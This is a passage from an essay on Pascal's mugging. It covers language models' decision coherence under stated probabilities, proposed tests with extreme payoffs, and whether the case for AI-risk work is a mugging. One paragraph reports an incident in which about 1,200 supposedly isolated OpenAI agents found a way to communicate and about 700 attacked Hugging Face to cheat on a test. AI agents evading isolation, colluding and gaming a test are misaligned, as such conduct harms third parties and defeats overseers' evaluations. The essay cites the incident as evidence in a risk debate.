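When the models had to answer directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. They also changed their estimates when the costs appeared, although the evidence about the student was the same. Yamin and colleagues then trained them on examples in which the original estimate stayed the same and the decision followed from it. When the examples included the calculation, three of the models made the wrong choice less than 2% of the time on familiar kinds of problems. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs.

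This is useful for a model that advises a college, but under the same rule the model should also pay the mugger. If five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life and the stranger offers a googol lives, then a is 10⁻³ and b is 10¹⁰⁰, so the model should pay if it gives his story a probability of at least about 10⁻¹⁰³. It would pay if it estimated the chance at one in a trillion, but refuse if it rounded that chance down to zero.

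The other half of the training could make things worse. The cost of supporting a student doesn't change how likely the student is to drop out, so the models were right to learn that stakes shouldn't affect their beliefs. In the mugging, however, the size of the payoff is part of the stranger's claim, and a bigger promise can be a reason to believe him less. Bostrom's Pascal lost his wallet because he gave every promise the same probability, however large it was. A model that applied the lesson too broadly would make the same mistake.

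None of this has happened in an experiment. Yamin and colleagues used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and in their problems one mistake was never more than ten times as bad as the other. Coherence doesn't require unbounded utility, so a developer could train a model to act on its own estimates and still cap how much any outcome can count. The training also taught models to withhold a decision when the prompt omitted how bad one of the mistakes would be, but this doesn't protect against a mugger who states his offer clearly.

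### What a real test would need

Apart from the St Petersburg game, the tests with stated odds stay far from the gambles that cause the problem.

| Test | Smallest chance of the top prize | Top prize |
|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | about 1 in 2 | $1 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues, money gambles | 1 in 2 | $15 million |
| Ge and colleagues | 1 in 10 | 5,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, 20-toss game | 1 in 524,288 | about $1 million |
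| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ happy days |

Mikaelson and colleagues themselves say that researchers should study very low probabilities of extreme payoffs, because these matter for safety. The prizes are also mostly money or tokens. A model that grows cautious with $10 million may be copying people, who have little use for a second $10 million. Its caution is weak evidence of whether it would give less weight to a second ten million lives.

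These tests also give the odds or involve ordinary events, while the mugger's victim has to decide how much to believe an extraordinary story. Controlled experiments in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025) give some reason for optimism, because models discounted claims from people with a motive to mislead, much as human subjects do. But discounting a sales pitch takes only a modest reduction in probability, and a promise of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would outweigh a reduction of that size.

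Researchers could test this directly by keeping the stranger and his story the same and raising only the number of lives he promises, from ten to a googolplex and beyond. In separate sessions, they would ask the model how likely he is to deliver, how good the result would be, and whether it would pay him. If the model's probability fell in proportion to the promise, it would be applying something like a leverage penalty. If its rating of the result stopped rising, it would be putting a limit on how good an outcome can be. If it always refused even though its own estimates implied it should pay, the refusal would have some other cause, and training the model for coherence might remove it.

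The researchers would also have to disguise the story, because language models were probably trained on many discussions of Pascal's mugging and may repeat the usual answer if they recognize the puzzle. Ge and colleagues altered their classic gambles for this reason. A better disguise might be a routine task in which the model manages a budget and comes across a very unlikely disaster that it could spend the money to prevent.

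## Is the case for working on AI risk itself a Pascal's mugging?

People who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe are sometimes told that they have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. The argument goes that humanity could have an enormous number of descendants, so even a tiny chance of saving them is worth more in expectation than anything you could do for people today. If the chance is smaller than you thought, assuming more descendants can make up for it. Supporters of almost any project could then ask for your money without showing that the project is likely to work, just as the mugger does.

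The comparison is familiar enough that Techdirt, a technology news site, jokingly filed Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) under its "Pascal's-AI-wager" department.

### A pint to save humanity

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* makes the charge in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. A mugger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and nobody else is close to one for this plague. But the brewery is behind on its electricity bill and will lose its power unless it gets another £2. The mugger has left his wallet at home, so he asks Pascal to buy him a pint.

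Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real. If it is, he gives the story about the brewery one chance in a million. Together that makes one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger has brought some published research on the future, which suggests that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, that leaves room for about 10 quadrillion lives:

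10¹⁶ lives × 1/10¹⁵ = 10 expected lives

Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance something else will kill everyone before the billion years are up. The mugger divides his estimate by 100, which still leaves a tenth of a life for the price of a pint, and Pascal buys him the drink. The mugger says a tenth of a life is 200 days, but by his own figure of 20,000 days per life, it is about 2,000.

The mugger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him every waking moment from now on. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two grocery shops. On the way to the first, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. But the first shop's packaging is a soothing blue, while the second's is a fierce orange that might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. Pascal hopes that such stories cancel out. The mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly, which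 was also the problem with the "many muggers" response.

Pascal gave up too early on his objection about later disasters. A 99% chance of extinction over a billion years is an optimistic assumption, because it implies a risk of less than one in two million per century. If the risk were 1% per century, humanity would last about another 100 centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, the future would then contain 10¹¹ lives instead of 10¹⁶, and the pint would be worth a ten-thousandth of a life. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 would do about five times as much good with the £2.

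This matters outside the pub too. Preventing an AI catastrophe saves 10¹⁶ lives only if hardly anything else threatens humanity afterwards.

### "But if there's even a chance"

Supporters of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that its goal was important enough to justify a donation even if its arguments were weak, its staff were less capable than one would like and its probability of success was tiny. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging, and he thought such issues were at the core of many of his differences with the institute's supporters. He pointed out that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument.

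He objected to giving to one particular institute regardless of the odds, but he considered reducing extinction risks a fairly promising cause for philanthropy. He suggested that donors who cared about it could put their money into a fund with "existential risk" in its name until a better organization came along.

His own odds weren't tiny either. He was more than 90% doubtful about Friendliness, which still left up to a 10% chance that it would matter.

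Karnofsky's more damaging criticism was that the institute might increase the risk of extinction. He expected its work to have no effect, but thought that if it had one, it would be harmful, because it would encourage people to build agents instead of tools. If he was right, the expected harm from a donation grows with the size of the future at stake.

### High stakes and low probabilities

Yudkowsky's main reply is that high stakes don't make a probability low. In *Pascal's Muggle* he complains that people keep assuming otherwise, a mistake he had named the "Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy". The trouble with Pascal's wager is its tiny probability and its rival gods, not its large payoff. A skeptic makes the mistake by dismissing cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope of reviving them, as Pascal's wager just because it could give you another thousand years of life.

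One reader of Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013) estimated the odds for cryonics. He gave four conditions probabilities of at least 95%, 80%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. If you find that far too optimistic, your disagreement is about cryonics rather than decision theory.

Yudkowsky eventually put his argument in a title, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. A reader objected that in any wager with a finite payoff, the probability has to be high enough for the expected value to favor paying. The victim may therefore be someone who has accepted a probability that is much too high, such as 1 in 2,000. This is a good point. Quoting a large probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't answer the charge of Pascal's mugging unless there is some reason to believe the number.

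Yudkowsky also says that the puzzle he described in 2007 was about stakes larger than the visible universe, with its 10⁸⁰ atoms. He regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people now use it for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes charity, whatever its odds.

He is right about the mathematics. If nothing can be worth more than 10⁸⁰ lives, utility has an upper limit and de Blanc's sums converge. But Balfour's mugger promises only 10¹⁶ lives, well below that limit. An agent that counts every life equally will still buy him a pint if it thinks there is a one in 10¹⁵ chance that he will keep his promise.

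Yudkowsky answers this differently. He refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts when he makes plans, and he thinks that anyone who chases a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. He also expects people who live just before the arrival of superintelligence to have plenty of medium-sized chances to affect the whole future, so they don't need tiny ones. If $10 billion of research would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, £2 given to that research would lower it by more than two in a trillion on average. That is over 2,000 times what Pascal gets from the pint, so even a devoted maximizer of expected utility should refuse the mugger.

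But this works only if such research exists.

### Three different probabilities

Arguments about whether AI risk is Pascalian often conflate the probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe, that a field of research can prevent it, and that one person or donation makes the difference.

Recent estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe are far higher than one in a quadrillion. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gives a figure of over 10%. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who has said both that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number and that he actually thinks the risk is more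 than 50%. Bensinger and colleagues themselves expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths.

**The case assumes that research can prevent extinction.** Suppose again that the field spends $10 billion and this lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. That saves 82 million lives in expectation, though there is a 99% chance the money makes no difference to whether we survive.

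The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses a smaller number in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He says that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. Eight million is about 0.1% of everyone alive, so he means a drop of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced straight after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, later asked Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

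A $5,000 donation is one two-millionth of the $10 billion. If every dollar is equally useful, the donation has a one in 200 million chance of preventing extinction, so it saves about 41 lives in expectation.

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky denies that a one in 200 million chance of saving the world is a mugging, though it sounds like one. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar adds only a tiny amount to the probability of success. In his view, the case for such an effort would be Pascal's wager only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of success and its supporters used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

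This distinction doesn't matter to an agent that simply maximizes expected utility, because a one in 200 million chance is worth the same wherever it comes from. But it matters to someone who ignores small probabilities and judges similar choices together, as the operators of Kosonen's million asteroid defenses had to. Two million of these donors together have a 1% chance of preventing extinction. If two million people each paid a mugger like Bostrom's, the chance that any of them got anything would be about one in five billion.

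Even people who defend work on AI risk disagree about which probabilities are too small to act on. In a comment under the same post, Yudkowsky says he is usually fine with dropping a one-time probability of 0.1% from his calculations, but would be uncomfortable building his life around one of 10%. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the limit much lower. It argues that a 1 in 1,000 risk makes a cause less promising than a 1 in 10 risk but can't be dismissed out of hand, whereas 10⁻¹⁰ seems reasonably Pascalian. Gowers's 0.1% is ten million times as large as that, yet Yudkowsky is usually fine with dropping a probability of that size, though he could still support the mathematicians as part of a larger effort with better odds.

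### Making up a number

The economist Tim Harford doubts that such estimates mean much. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that people who find the question too complicated just make up a number. (P(doom) is a common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys us.) Irving more or less concedes this about his own figure, saying that he is "not claiming precision" and that 50% reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain unresolved.

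Benthall (2026) makes a related complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He breaks risk down into the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. For AI, the exposure is as large as it could be, because it includes every human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. The hazard is just "AI", which he thinks is far too vague a word for a discussion of extinction. The mugger's offer likewise attaches an enormous payoff to a vague story.

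Still, an estimate can be very rough without being Pascalian. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% rather than Irving's 50%, his estimate is too high by a factor of 50. It would have to be too high by a factor of five quadrillion for the catastrophe to be as unlikely as Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise.

Skeptics can make up numbers too. Yudkowsky tells a story about Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that nuclear chain reactions might be possible. Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, but Fermi called it a "remote possibility". Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent isn't remote if we may die of it.

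Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's real mistake was the ten percent estimate, not a failure to multiply a small probability by a large impact. Nothing in known physics made a chain reaction unlikely, and he suspects that Fermi would have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. People often get a low probability by listing everything that has to happen first. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give odds of about 1 in 1,000. But if 100 independent routes lead to the same disaster, each with those odds, the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 9%.

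There is also some evidence, as Moody reports. The evaluation group METR investigated an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them worked together to attack the website Hugging Face so they could cheat on a test. This is ordinary evidence of a kind that the man in the alley never provides, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everybody.

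Others suspect the motives of the people giving the warnings. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed, and Benthall notes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It is reasonable to discount a warning from someone who profits from it, as it is to doubt a mugger who claims magical powers and wants your wallet. But Irving wants to pause AI development, which would not serve the industry's interests. Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI until recently, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

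Much of the public argument in the fall of 2026 was about how dangerous AI is. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the psychologist's arguments that it might not be so dangerous. If Pinker is right, you can set aside AI risk for the same reason you set aside any other unlikely danger.

The estimate of what research can achieve deserves more suspicion, because nobody can rerun history without AI risk research to see what difference it made. The effect might be zero or, as Karnofsky feared, harmful. Gowers gives his 0.1% only as a hypothetical.

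### Voting and seat belts

People accept long odds in everyday life without feeling mugged. Suppose your vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and that the better candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off. Your vote is then worth $3,000 to the country in expectation, which easily justifies spending half an hour in a queue.

Seat belts are similar. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, so the chance of a death on a ten-mile trip is roughly 1 in 10 million. You buckle up anyway. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would skip both the vote and the belt, unless they considered many votes or trips together.

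These examples defend the donor's one in 200 million well, but they help less with the other two probabilities. Over 800,000 miles of driving, the risk of a death adds up to about 1%, which we know because people have crashed so often. Elections also happen regularly, and a few are very close. An AI that could kill everyone would be the first of its kind, so nobody can look up how often research prevents such a disaster.

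Some votes are not sensible long shots. If only 1% of voters support your candidate, your chance of deciding the election is so small that most people would not take it seriously, however large the benefit to the country. Giving to a research program with no real prospect of working would be like voting for that candidate, no matter how many other people donated.

### How many people have to be at stake?

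Some versions of the case for working on AI risk, including Balfour's, depend on an enormous future population. If Pascal counts only the 8.2 billion people alive now, a one in a quadrillion chance of saving them is worth about four hours of one person's life. The same £2 would buy about ten days of life through the charity that saves a life for $5,000, so he should refuse the pint and give the money to the charity.

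That charity would save two million people with $10 billion, if it could spend that much as effectively as it spends smaller sums. To match this, research that costs the same would have to lower the probability of extinction by an amount that depends on whose lives count.

| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk that saves two million expected lives |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people alive now | 1 in 4,100 |
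| 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, counting each as one life | 1 in 5 × 10⁷³ |

A hopeless program would fail the test in the first row. A field that could lower the risk by one percentage point would pass it by a factor of about 41, and Gowers's mathematicians would pass if they spent the whole $10 billion on their 0.1%. In the last row, almost anything passes, including most of what the mugger might suggest.

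*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, says people are very bad at reasoning about tiny chances of huge payoffs. If the future is big enough, a one in a sextillion (10²¹) chance of improving it seems more important than anything else you could do. But once you take one such chance seriously, you have to consider all the others. For example, your main effect on history might be to delay a stranger on the way home, so that a different child is conceived and grows up to be the wisest person who ever lived.

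Basing the case on people alive now also avoids a dispute about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014), Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been somewhat tight-lipped about the value of the far future because he found it hard to explain what he thought. A donor who is just as unsure can leave future people out of the calculation. Gowers does so when he multiplies 0.1% by the number of people now living, and when he wonders whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he believed the risk was 30% and did little about it.
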